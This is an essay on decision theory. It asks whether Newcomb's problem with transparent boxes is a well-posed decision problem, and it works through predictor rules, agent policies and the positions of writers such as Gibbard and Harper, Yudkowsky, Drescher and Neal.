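# Is Newcomb's Problem with Transparent Boxes a Decision Problem?

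## Newcomb's problem and the version with two transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. A being that is very good at predicting people's choices offers someone two boxes. It has already either filled one of them or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the person would choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take only one.

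In the transparent version, the chooser sees what both boxes hold before choosing. This reveals the forecast, so the chooser can either do what the forecaster expected or do the reverse. Some people have concluded that the transparent version is therefore not a proper decision problem. Whether they are right depends on details that the usual description leaves out.

### The original problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being, the Predictor, whose forecasts they trusted enormously. The Predictor has often forecast your choices, and as far as you know it has never been wrong about you. It has also often forecast what other people, many of them much like you, would do in this same situation. In front of you are a small box, which holds $1,000 in plain view, and a large box, which is closed. You may take only the large box (one-box)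 or take both (two-box). If the Predictor expected you to one-box, it put $1,000,000 in the large box. If it expected you to two-box, it left the large box empty. It did this before you came to choose, and you cannot change the contents now.

| Your choice | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the Predictor's record. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) supposes it is right 99% of the time. Someone who one-boxes has a 99% chance of finding the million, which is worth $990,000 on average. Someone who two-boxes has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which is worth $11,000 on average. With these sums, the Predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher average.

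The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that doing so pays exactly $1,000 more in each column of the table. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, strengthens it by imagining a large box with no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see whether the million is there. She cannot signal to you, but whatever she sees, she knows that you will leave with more money if you take both boxes. Decision theorists call this reasoning dominance: you should choose one act over another if it does better in every possible state of the world and your choice cannot affect which state is the real one.

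Nozick favored taking two boxes, but he wasn't confident that the argument would persuade one-boxers. He returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. By 1993 he thought that people weigh both kinds of consideration, and that with a million dollars on one side and a thousand on the other, the argument for one box usually far outweighs the argument for two.

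In a footnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick adds that the Predictor leaves the large box empty if it expects you to choose at random, say by flipping a coin.

### Three theories of choice

The dispute over which boxes to take has become a dispute between decision theories. In all three theories relevant here, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Below, V is what the agent ends up with, x is whatever it has observed, a is an act, and E is the expected value.

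**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the rule of choosing the act with the highest E(V | x, a), the expected payoff given that you observed x and did a. Under EDT, an act ranks higher if learning that you had done it would be good news. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in the box, so an agent following EDT normally one-boxes.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** replaces that quantity with E(V | x, do(a)), where "do" stands for an intervention. The agent imagines setting its act to a, works out what this would cause, and leaves everything else as it was. The act does not affect whether the large box is full, so the probability p that it is full is the same either way. One-boxing is worth p times $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so an agent following CDT two-boxes whatever p is.

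EDT does not do better than CDT in every problem. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary gene that makes people chew gum and also gives most of them fatal throat abscesses. Gum protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. But chewing is very bad news, because it suggests that you carry the gene. On the usual reading, an agent following EDT refuses the gum and loses the protection, while an agent following CDT chews. Some defenders of EDT reply that a self-aware agent would already have noticed its craving, so chewing would give it no new evidence, but Yudkowsky notes that they take the same reasoning to favour two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

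**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running, or have been modelled, in more than one place. If F is the agent's own decision procedure, the agent chooses the action a for which E(V | do(F(x) = a)) is highest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other's answer changing too. The Predictor forecasts by modelling the agent's procedure, so when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that the Predictor foresaw this. It therefore one-boxes. The gene's presence doesn't depend on a model of anyone's reasoning, so the same agent chews the gum.

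FDT requires the agent to reason about what would be true if its decision procedure had returned a different output, even though a procedure that returns "one-box" could not have returned anything else on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

All three theories agree that if an agent learns of the problem before the Predictor makes its forecast, it should bind itself to one-box if it can, because that commitment causes the Predictor to put the million in. They disagree about what an agent should do if it made no such commitment and is now standing in front of the boxes.

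### Learning what the large box holds

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), a classic statement of CDT, told the story in a different order. The subject first takes whatever is in the large box and learns what it is, then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Yudkowsky, who quotes the passage, named this version the Transparent Newcomb's Problem. The name is slightly inaccurate, since the large box is opaque and the subject learns its contents by emptying it, but when deciding about the thousand, the subject knows as much as if both boxes were transparent.

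They imagined results from a million participants. Most found the large box empty and took the thousand dollars. One per cent, or 10,000 people, found the million. Of these, one per cent, or 100 people, also took the thousand, and the other 9,900 left it. When asked why, those who left it said, in effect, that people who would take the thousand in that position do not get to be millionaires.

Gibbard and Harper thought that these 9,900 had acted irrationally by the standards of both EDT and CDT. In the original problem, EDT favours one box because one-boxing is evidence that the million is there, but someone who already has the million needs no such evidence. On the scale that they use, taking the thousand is worth 101 and leaving it is worth 100, and there is nothing else to consider.

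They were arguing against a popular case for one-boxing, which they put as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" People who one-box tend to leave the experiment as millionaires, and people who two-box do not. They argued that if this shows one-boxing is rational in the original problem, it also shows that one should leave the thousand after taking the million in this version, since the people disposed to leave it are again the ones who tend to get rich. They found that conclusion absurd and inferred that something was wrong with the argument. They explained the riches by saying that a Predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky instead accepts the conclusion and would leave the thousand.

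The invented figures give each side less support than it might like. The hundred people who found the million and also took the thousand received the most, $1,001,000 each, because the Predictor misjudged them. The other 990,000 people did not find the million, so nobody knows how many of them would have left the thousand if they had. Only 10,000 of the million trials tested how well the Predictor forecasts what people do on finding the million, whereas all of them tested how well it forecasts what people do with whatever they find. The passage, as Yudkowsky quotes it, does not specify which kind of forecast the Predictor's excellent record refers to.

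More recent statements of the problem are more definite on this point and often credit a different source. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, although one of them had traced it to Gibbard and Harper seven years earlier. Gibbard and Harper's 1978 chapter has the better claim to the basic idea of choosing with the contents known, and their discussion paper of the same title dates from January 1976. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, both boxes are transparent from the start, and the Predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. Arbital's online reference page *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* has the same condition, and its Predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but could still be wrong in the next.

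### Four policies

In the original problem, "one-box" or "two-box" completely describes what an agent will do. When the boxes are transparent, an agent may make one choice if it sees a full box and another if it sees an empty one. A complete description is therefore a policy, which is a rule that assigns a choice to each thing the agent might see. There are four possible policies, because the agent might see either of two things and has two choices in each case.

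| Policy | On seeing the large box full | On seeing the large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant one-boxer | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | One-boxes, gets $0 |
| Constant two-boxer | Two-boxes, gets $1,001,000 | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |
| Copying policy | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |
| Contrarian policy | Two-boxes, gets $1,001,000 | One-boxes, gets $0 |

The essay *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* calls the same four one-boxer, two-boxer, conformist and rebel. It sensibly cautions that these names are shorthand for what an agent turns out to do, not for a fixed trait that the agent could look up in itself beforehand.

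The table shows only what each policy collects once the contents of the boxes are fixed. The constant two-boxer gets the most in each column, and the constant one-boxer looks foolish for leaving with nothing when it finds an empty box and could have taken $1,000. But the table doesn't rank the policies overall, because it leaves out how often an agent with each policy sees a full box. That frequency depends entirely on the Predictor, and with $1,000,000 at stake it matters much more than the payoff differences within a column.

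The copying policy resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Each player therefore gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do far worse than two cooperators. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's move in place of the contents of the large box. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Similarly, an agent with the copying policy leaves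 the $1,000 if the Predictor has filled the large box and takes it if the Predictor has not, which is why some writers also call that policy "tit for tat".

For the two constant policies, the Predictor's task is as simple as in Nozick's original 1969 problem. These agents make the same choice whatever they see, so the Predictor can predict it before deciding whether to fill the large box. The choice of an agent with the copying or the contrarian policy depends on whether the Predictor puts the million in. Nozick's footnote covers people who flip coins but not people who look first, because in the original problem they couldn't see whether the million was there. It therefore leaves open what the Predictor does with an agent whose choice depends on what it sees.

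## What it takes to be a decision problem

Critics who deny that the transparent version is a proper decision problem could be making several different complaints, and answering one doesn't answer the others. They could mean that the person looking into the boxes has no well-defined choice, or that the Predictor pays people for something other than their decisions, so leaving poor doesn't show that someone reasoned badly. They could also mean that no Predictor can behave as the story describes towards every possible agent, or merely that the story, even if it makes sense, is no longer Newcomb's problem.

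### The choice in front of the boxes

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) lists the usual ingredients of a decision problem: a set of acts, a set of states of the world, an outcome for each pair of act and state, and an agent with a probability for each state and a value for each outcome. All of these are present when someone sees that the large box is full. There are two acts, and only one state still has any probability. One-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Someone who sees that the large box is empty chooses between nothing and $1,000.

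The Predictor's rule plays no part in this. The choice would be the same if someone had left the million there by mistake. So as a choice on the spot, the problem is well posed and rather easy, even if the rest of the story is incoherent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, attribute this reasoning to agents following EDT or CDT, who therefore take both boxes.

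But some theories don't evaluate the choice this way. MacDermott and colleagues write D̃ for the decision rule behind it, which here is the agent's policy. EDT and CDT both take what the agent has seen as given. In their version of FDT, the agent instead picks the policy with the highest expected payoff U:E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

This formula does not include what the agent has seen. To calculate the quantity, an agent has to know how likely it is to find a full box under each policy, which depends on the Predictor's rule. A description that is complete for an agent following CDT can therefore be incomplete for one following FDT.

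Levinstein and Soares encountered the same situation in Murder Lesion, a case they take from the philosopher James Joyce. You have a gun aimed at a despot and care only about whether your country is better off. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, which makes life in the country worse (−30). One in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit (+10). Not shooting is worth 0.

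An agent following CDT can start calculating at once because she imagines setting her act directly. An agent following FDT imagines a fixed procedure returning a different output. A lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns, so she needs to know how the lesion and the procedure jointly produce the act, which the story doesn't specify. Levinstein and Soares fill in the story by supposing that hard-wired habits sometimes override the procedure, and they find that FDT then favours shooting. They allow that other ways of filling it in would have different right answers.

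So anyone who calls the transparent problem complete because the choice between two known sums is clear has already assumed, as some decision theories do, that only the contents of the boxes matter.

### Payment for decisions

Gibbard and Harper said that the Predictor rewards predicted irrationality. If so, the fact that two-boxers win less money doesn't show that they chose irrationally. Yudkowsky tries to specify when a poor result does count against an agent's way of deciding, and starts with cases where it clearly doesn't.

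Suppose a Predictor hates the followers of some decision theory, Q. Before the agents choose, it examines each of them, leaves the large box empty for followers of Q and fills it for everyone else. Followers of Q end up poorer, but no decision of theirs would have helped, and everybody might as well take both boxes. In another case, a superintelligence offers a choice between $1,000 in box A and $2,000 in box B, and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. Picking A in order to save her would not work, because the superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts and would see that the agent had still reasoned from consequences.

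Yudkowsky calls a problem **decision-determined** if all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whatever reasoning led them to it. Past results alone cannot establish that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype sick for a month and people of another sick for a day. If everyone who has tried B so far happened to have the first genotype, then everyone who chose the same vaccine has had the same outcome, even though B's outcome also depends on genotype.

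The definition therefore concerns the problem's mechanism, the step-by-step method for computing what each agent gets. The only property of the agent that a step may refer to is what sort of choice the agent makes in a decision it faces earlier or later in the story. Steps may involve chance, so a problem in which the Predictor fills the box for one-boxers only 90% of the time still qualifies, although one-boxers will then receive different amounts. In the original Newcomb's problem, the mechanism uses the agent's choice twice, when the Predictor fills the box and when the agent takes one box or both, and uses nothing else about the agent.

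A problem is **action-determined** if the mechanism refers only to acts that the agent has already performed. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not vice versa. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the Predictor responds to an act that the agent has yet to perform. Yudkowsky argues that no other way of deciding can do systematically better than CDT on action-determined problems.

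For the wider class, Yudkowsky constructs an imaginary agent, Gloria, who knows the problem's mechanism, works out the average payoff associated with each possible decision, and makes the decision with the highest average. In Newcomb's problem, that decision is one-boxing. No agent can systematically beat Gloria on a decision-determined problem. This is true by construction, and Yudkowsky does not infer from it that she is rational. It does follow that an agent who follows CDT and expects to meet such problems will wish to be like her.

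A defender of CDT can still object that decisions exist to produce effects, and that a Predictor who responds to them in advance is as arbitrary as one who pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver will spend $20 on food and gas to get you out only if he expects you to pay him $100 once you are home. He is a good judge of character, so if you would not pay, he leaves you there. He wants the $100 and has no view about rationality.

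I find this a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. It bears more on transparent boxes than on closed ones, since the passenger is already safe when he decides whether to pay. But the case is not pure, because some people blush more than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and are wrong. As Yudkowsky admits, a real driver's judgement would partly track such things as well as the decision, and Gloria's method does not strictly apply.

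Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem is not a pure case either. Under the rule in his footnote about coin-flippers, someone who one-boxes because a coin landed heads does worse than someone who one-boxes after reflection, although they made the same choice. Yudkowsky avoids this by assuming that nobody has a coin, or that the Predictor can foresee how coins will land.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sees no reason for the footnote's ban on randomising. People often randomise in games, and Neal compares the ban to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Neal also mentions Aaronson's gentler rule, under which the Predictor fills the box with probability p if it expects you to one-box with probability p. If the probability counts as the decision, this rule makes the problem decision-determined again, though the Predictor may then be right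 only half the time.

### Decisions the agent never faces

The definition allows the mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent "does definitely face" at some point. This clause matters little when the large box is closed, but it poses a problem when the boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky includes it so that a decision-determined problem uses no more information about the agent than an action-determined one. The agent makes the same number of choices in both, and those choices determine the outcome.

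In the common form of the transparent problem, the Predictor follows the full-box rule, filling the large box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million therefore finds the large box empty. It misses out on the million because of a choice it would have made on seeing a full box, but it never sees one. So the definition, read strictly, excludes this problem.

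The clause has some point because two agents can perform the same act and get different payoffs. Suppose the Predictor makes no mistakes. A constant one-boxer finds a full box, one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A contrarian agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so it finds an empty one, one-boxes and gets nothing. The agents differ only in what the contrarian would have done if its box had been full.

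The unconditional rule satisfies the clause. Under this rule, the Predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent will in fact one-box. The rule qualifies because every agent faces the choice of which boxes to take, and the mechanism involves no other choice. However, this rule has trouble with contrarian agents.

Yudkowsky can hardly have meant to exclude the transparent problem, since the same work argues that any agent content with its own way of deciding would leave the thousand behind. The natural fix is to count the whole policy as the decision. Gloria would then compare four policies instead of two acts, and the full-box rule would pass, because what an agent receives depends only on its policy and on chance. But the problem would no longer depend only on choices that agents actually make.

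Later work leaves the same question open. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair when the agent is not mistaken about its situation and its payoff depends only on how it behaves "in the dilemma at hand". They set aside problems that punish an agent for what it would do in some other problem, such as one where a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Whether the transparent boxes are fair then depends on whether seeing a full box and seeing an empty box count as one dilemma or two. Someone looking at an empty box could reasonably complain that the Predictor has punished her for how she would behave in a different dilemma.

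Yudkowsky and Soares evidently count such cases as decision problems. To illustrate the strengths of FDT, they describe a blackmailer with a program that, once started, will publish damaging information unless her victim sends her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts the victim perfectly, and starts the program only if the victim would pay on receiving her letter. A victim who would refuse therefore never gets a letter, and gains from a decision that never comes up, just as an agent who would two-box on seeing a full box loses from such a decision.

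One argument for treating the whole story as a single dilemma is that one description, given in advance, covers both things the agent might see. An agent following EDT or CDT will not find this compelling, because it starts from what it has already seen. The notion of fairness was supposed to help decide between the theories, but in the transparent case people who disagree about the theories will tend to disagree about fairness too.

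It has a further weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet the original agent always loses, while others may win. Intuitively this is unfair to the original agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning such a problem into an equivalent one that is unfair to someone else.

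An accurate Predictor doesn't make a problem fair, either. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the Predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT and knows this should take both boxes, because the forecast doesn't depend on how she decides. By Yudkowsky's definition, this problem is not decision-determined.

### A story that works for every policy

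An agent that compares policies needs a result for each one, including the foolish ones. The unconditional rule doesn't provide these results if the Predictor must also be right about everyone. A contrarian agent does the opposite of what the box shows, so either forecast is wrong. An agent with the copying policy makes either forecast right, so the rule doesn't determine which one the Predictor makes. Neal follows a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger in citing both agents as reasons to call the transparent scenarios "not entirely coherent".

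We can't dismiss the contrarian's policy as a bad one until the story specifies what the Predictor does with it. A contrarian who finds an empty box forgoes $1,000, which may not seem sensible, but one who finds a full box leaves with $1,001,000, the largest sum on offer.

MacDermott and colleagues discuss two repairs. The philosopher Christopher Meacham, in a 2010 paper, stipulates that agents may not follow policies that falsify the prediction. This makes the story consistent, but it takes an option away from the agent in a problem about what the agent should choose. MacDermott and colleagues adopt the other repair, in which the Predictor forecasts what the agent would do on making a particular observation, as under the full-box rule. The Predictor foresees that the contrarian would two-box on seeing a full box, so it leaves the box empty. Whatever the contrarian then does cannot make the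 forecast wrong, because the forecast was only about what it would do on seeing a full box.

They derive this from a general principle: an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the decision itself. Draw each variable as a point, with an arrow from it to whatever depends on it. In the transparent problem an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the prediction before deciding. If another arrow runs back from the decision to the prediction, the two form a loop, and the usual kind of probability model, which allows no loops, cannot represent the problem. If the prediction depends on the policy instead, there is no loop, and the probabilities multiply in order:

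P(policy, contents, act) = P(policy) × P(contents | policy) × P(act | contents, policy)

The middle factor is the Predictor's rule, together with its error rate. The story is possible for all four policies whatever probabilities this factor assigns.

The difficulty with the unconditional rule does not depend on any view about causes. MacDermott and colleagues consider the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases where it two-boxes. A contrarian agent falsifies that claim too, provided the claim is about that particular agent. If the 99% is an average over many agents, the Predictor can be wrong about an occasional contrarian and still be right 99% of the time.

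The unconditional rule satisfies the strict reading of decision-determination, because it involves only a choice that every agent faces, but it is inconsistent for some policies. The full-box rule is consistent for every policy but fails the strict reading, because some agents never face the choice it involves. To satisfy both demands, one therefore has to accept that the decision in a transparent problem is the choice of a policy.

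### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

Neal sets out thirteen conditions that a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. Most are uncontroversial, such as that the boxes' contents cannot change once the Predictor has filled them. Two of them concern what the participant knows. The participant may know everything about the setup, including how accurate the Predictor is and perhaps something of its method, but not the prediction itself. And nothing that the participant knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the act. If C means that the prediction is correct, R is the Predictor's known accuracy and B is everything the participant knows, then

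Pr(C | one-box, B) = Pr(C | two-box, B) = R.

This second condition entitles a participant to apply the Predictor's general record to her own case. Without it, she might know something about herself that makes the record irrelevant.

Both conditions fail when the agent can see inside the large box. An agent who sees that it is full knows the prediction and can choose to make it true or false.

| What the participant sees | Chance that the prediction is correct if she one-boxes | Chance that it is correct if she two-boxes |
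|---|---|---|
| A closed large box | R | R |
| A full large box | 1 | 0 |
| An empty large box | 0 | 1 |

The last row is based on the unconditional rule. Under the full-box rule, if she sees an empty box, she learns what the predictor expected her to do with a full one, and her present act neither confirms nor refutes that prediction. She still knows the prediction, so the situation does not meet Neal's conditions.

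With a closed box, an agent following EDT values one-boxing at R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. If the agent can see that the box is full, these values become $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. An agent following CDT takes both whether or not it can see inside. Neal wants Newcomb's problem to bring out the conflict between the two theories, but they agree once the box's contents are visible.

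This can also happen when the large box is opaque. Viger, Hefer and Viger describe a game show on which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews the contestants. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates in the audience have just scoffed at somebody for taking one box. Neal points out that the contestant can work out what Cassandra must have predicted. She therefore effectively knows what is in the large box before she chooses.

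Neal then tries to repair the example by making her a newcomer who used to be a military intelligence officer and has not yet heard what her classmates think. Now she cannot infer the contents, and she faces a real Newcomb problem if she regards herself as a typical student. But if she thinks her unusual past sets her apart, the problem is not a real Newcomb problem for her, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be unable to predict what former intelligence officers will do.

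A participant who flips coins can be in the same position. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The Predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the flips, so it predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. If you have decided to one-box with probability 0.8, you know that it predicted one-boxing. Its prediction is then certain to be right if you one-box and wrong if you two-box, just as if you had seen a full box.

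To allow for such cases, Neal considers the weaker condition that nothing you know should change the overall chance that the prediction is correct. The coin-flipper meets this condition, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Someone looking at a full box would meet it only if she thought her chance of one-boxing was exactly R, and someone who has decided to take both boxes doesn't think that.

So the transparent version is not a Newcomb problem in Neal's sense. This affects how we classify it but is not in itself a defect. Gibbard and Harper's argument depended on the difference.

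### Older doubts about every Newcomb problem

Some writers reject Newcomb's problem even when the large box is closed. One group says the problem is underspecified. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that calling the Predictor highly accurate does not fix the probabilities an agent needs. If 99 out of 100 participants take both boxes, a Predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Neal replies that one can simply require the Predictor to be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately.

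Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also think that the problem is incomplete. As Neal reports their view, the problem has two readings, and the prediction depends probabilistically on the choice in only one of them. Neal answers that the other reading ignores the Predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the story, and that a prediction can depend probabilistically on a choice without being caused by it.

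The charge of underspecification is harder to dismiss when the boxes are transparent. Separate accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are no longer enough, because the same agent may one-box or two-box depending on whether she sees the million. We also have to specify which of these choices the Predictor is trying to forecast. As before, though, we can fix the underspecification by adding detail to the story.

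Others doubt that a Newcomb problem could occur. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the story seems to intend, and Arif Ahmed has called even a version with 90% accuracy science fiction. Neal responds by describing a Predictor that needs no special powers. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they will differ in how often they take one box. A Predictor with data on enough groups can therefore beat the 50.05% accuracy that EDT requires. But Neal thinks that only a simulation of the participant's thoughts could achieve near-perfect accuracy.

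This reply also applies to the transparent version under the full-box rule, because an experimenter with enough money could find out how different sorts of people behave when they see a million dollars, and then sort newcomers accordingly.

Mackie also worried that asking what to do is pointless if your character has already fixed your choice. Neal requires only that participants be free in the ordinary sense, able to reconsider and change their minds after the Predictor has filled the boxes. Transparent boxes make Mackie's worry more vivid if the Predictor is infallible, since someone who sees a full box can infer that she will leave the thousand. If the Predictor merely has a good record, she can infer only that people in her position usually leave it.

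The last group of doubts concerns circularity. Richard Jeffrey, who had once thought the problem might wreck the standard theory of rational choice, decided by 2004 that it was not a real decision problem. He compared it to Escher's staircase, which keeps climbing yet returns to where it began. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, takes up the comparison. To choose well, you have to consider the Predictor's forecast of the choice you are trying to make. Slezak concludes that you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against yourself, with the Predictor as a mirror, and that the problem is ill-formed.

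The blog post *Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (thiagovscoelho, 2026) gives a tidier argument to the same effect. It lists four assumptions: you know that the Predictor is accurate, you know that you will do what you think best, you know what you think best, and you do not know the prediction. You can infer the prediction from the first three, so the four cannot all be true.

The argument succeeds if the Predictor is infallible and the agent is certain of her own choice. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent who has settled on one box can be only 90% confident that the million is there, and no contradiction arises. Neal's Predictor, which bases its predictions on group membership, doesn't need to follow the participant's current reasoning, so not every Newcomb problem involves Slezak's mirror.

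The blog post's argument doesn't apply to transparent boxes, because the participant knows the prediction, which violates the fourth assumption. An infallible Predictor still can never show a full box to someone who will take both. Under the unconditional rule, the Predictor itself faces the staircase regress, since what the agent will do may depend on what the box contains, and what the box contains depends on what the Predictor expects the agent to do. Under the full-box rule, the Predictor only has to work out how the agent would respond to seeing a full box, which it can do before placing any money.

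## The objection from an agent that copies the predictor

In the months after Yudkowsky's paper came out, readers discussed it on the forum LessWrong. One of them, who had reached page 32, objected that the problem with transparent boxes is not decision-determined, meaning that what an agent receives depends on something besides what it decides. Their example was an agent that copies the predictor, a policy they called "tit for tat".

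1. An agent who can see into the large box may one-box if the Predictor has "cooperated" by filling it, and two-box if the Predictor has "defected" by leaving it empty.
2. Whatever the Predictor forecasts about this agent will then be correct.
3. So the Predictor needs some further criterion to tell it whether to fill the box, and this criterion is not the agent's decision.
4. So the problem is not decision-determined.
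5. So it may not be a Newcomb-like problem either.

The objector also argued that when the Predictor is filling the boxes, there is no fact yet about which type of decision this agent makes, so the Predictor cannot apply any rule based on that type.

The first step of the argument works if the Predictor follows the unconditional rule, filling the large box if and only if the agent will in fact one-box. Suppose the Predictor expects an agent with the copying policy (a copier) to one-box. It puts $1,000,000 in the large box, and the copier sees the money and takes only the large box. Suppose instead that it expects the copier to two-box. It leaves the large box empty, and the copier sees this and takes both boxes. The prediction is correct in both cases, but the copier gets $1,000,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

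A smarter Predictor would be no better off. It may know exactly how the copier responds to a full box and to an empty one, but it doesn't know which the copier will see, which depends on the Predictor's own choice.

If the objection succeeds, it weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments. The guarantee that nobody can systematically beat his imaginary agent Gloria would not cover transparent boxes, because the policy of copying the predictor would have no average payoff for her to consider.

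### What the Predictor forecasts

Drescher, in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, answered that the objection did not apply to the version in his book *Good and Real*. In that version the Predictor follows the full-box rule, so it need not forecast what the agent will actually do. One can think of its task as working out how the agent's physical make-up would behave in surroundings that include a full box, or as running the agent's source code with a full box as input.

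A copier would one-box on seeing the million, so the Predictor fills the box. If the Predictor left the box empty, the copier would take both boxes, and a spectator might well count this as a successful forecast. Drescher counts it as a mistake, because the copier would have left the thousand if the million had been there. Only a forecast of one-boxing would therefore be correct.

This answers the objection to Drescher's own version, but it makes the Predictor's record harder to check. Spectators can check a forecast of what the agent would do on seeing a full box only when the box is full, so a Predictor that left every box empty would never make a visible mistake. Arbital's Predictor follows the same rule and has been right in a couple of dozen games, but nobody could have confirmed that just by watching any game in which the box was empty.

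The objector did not invent the looser version. In another exchange with Drescher, a commenter recalled from memory that the million is in the large box if and only if you will decide to take only that box, which is the unconditional rule. The commenter then compared this with a description that Drescher had added to his post and found the two consistent. They are consistent for people who make the same choice whatever they see, and differ only for copiers and contrarians, so the difference is easy to miss.

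The objector accepted Drescher's reply and thought it worked because Drescher's Predictor runs the agent's algorithm with only one set of information. The same is true in the original problem, where the agent sees a closed box whether or not the million is inside. Drescher answered that this feature isn't essential and pointed to a variant in his book with two simulations. The objector agreed, "so long as all the decisions have defined responses".

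A Predictor can consult the agent's responses to both a full box and an empty one, provided it has a rule for every combination of responses. This condition is a better test than the objector's original one. The objector now described the unrepaired version as "two-decision determined" and "left undefined for half the bloody problem".

Half is exactly right if one counts policies. Of the four, the unconditional rule gives a definite result only for the two constant ones.

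### Two forecasts that would both come true

With the phrase "two-decision determined", the objector was trying to do justice to the view of a participant called Vladimir, apparently Vladimir Nesov, who had defended the version without Drescher's repair. Nesov looks at the situation from the Predictor's side. The Predictor must decide what to forecast, and the agent is part of its surroundings. It cannot know its forecast before making it, so it cannot know beforehand what an agent who reacts to the forecast will do. But it only needs to find a forecast that will come true once made, and any such forecast is enough.

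Any such forecast will do for the Predictor, but the copier has $999,000 riding on which one it picks. If p is the probability that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing when it meets a copier, the average payoff of the copying policy is

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000 + p × $999,000.

Nesov's reply leaves p open, so the objector is right that the Predictor needs a further criterion. But the completed problem could still be decision-determined. Yudkowsky allows a problem's payoffs to depend partly on chance, so the Predictor could toss a coin whenever it meets a copier. It could also always fill the box for copiers, or always leave it empty. In each case, if we count the whole policy as the decision, agents who make the same decision face the same prospects.

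A criterion would break the definition if it used some fact about the agent other than its decision. For example, the Predictor might fill the box only for copiers with blue eyes, or only for copiers who had reached their policy in a way it liked. The objector called for "some other, non-decision-determined criterion" without distinguishing this kind of criterion from a coin toss, which doesn't depend on the agent's decision but isn't another fact about the agent either.

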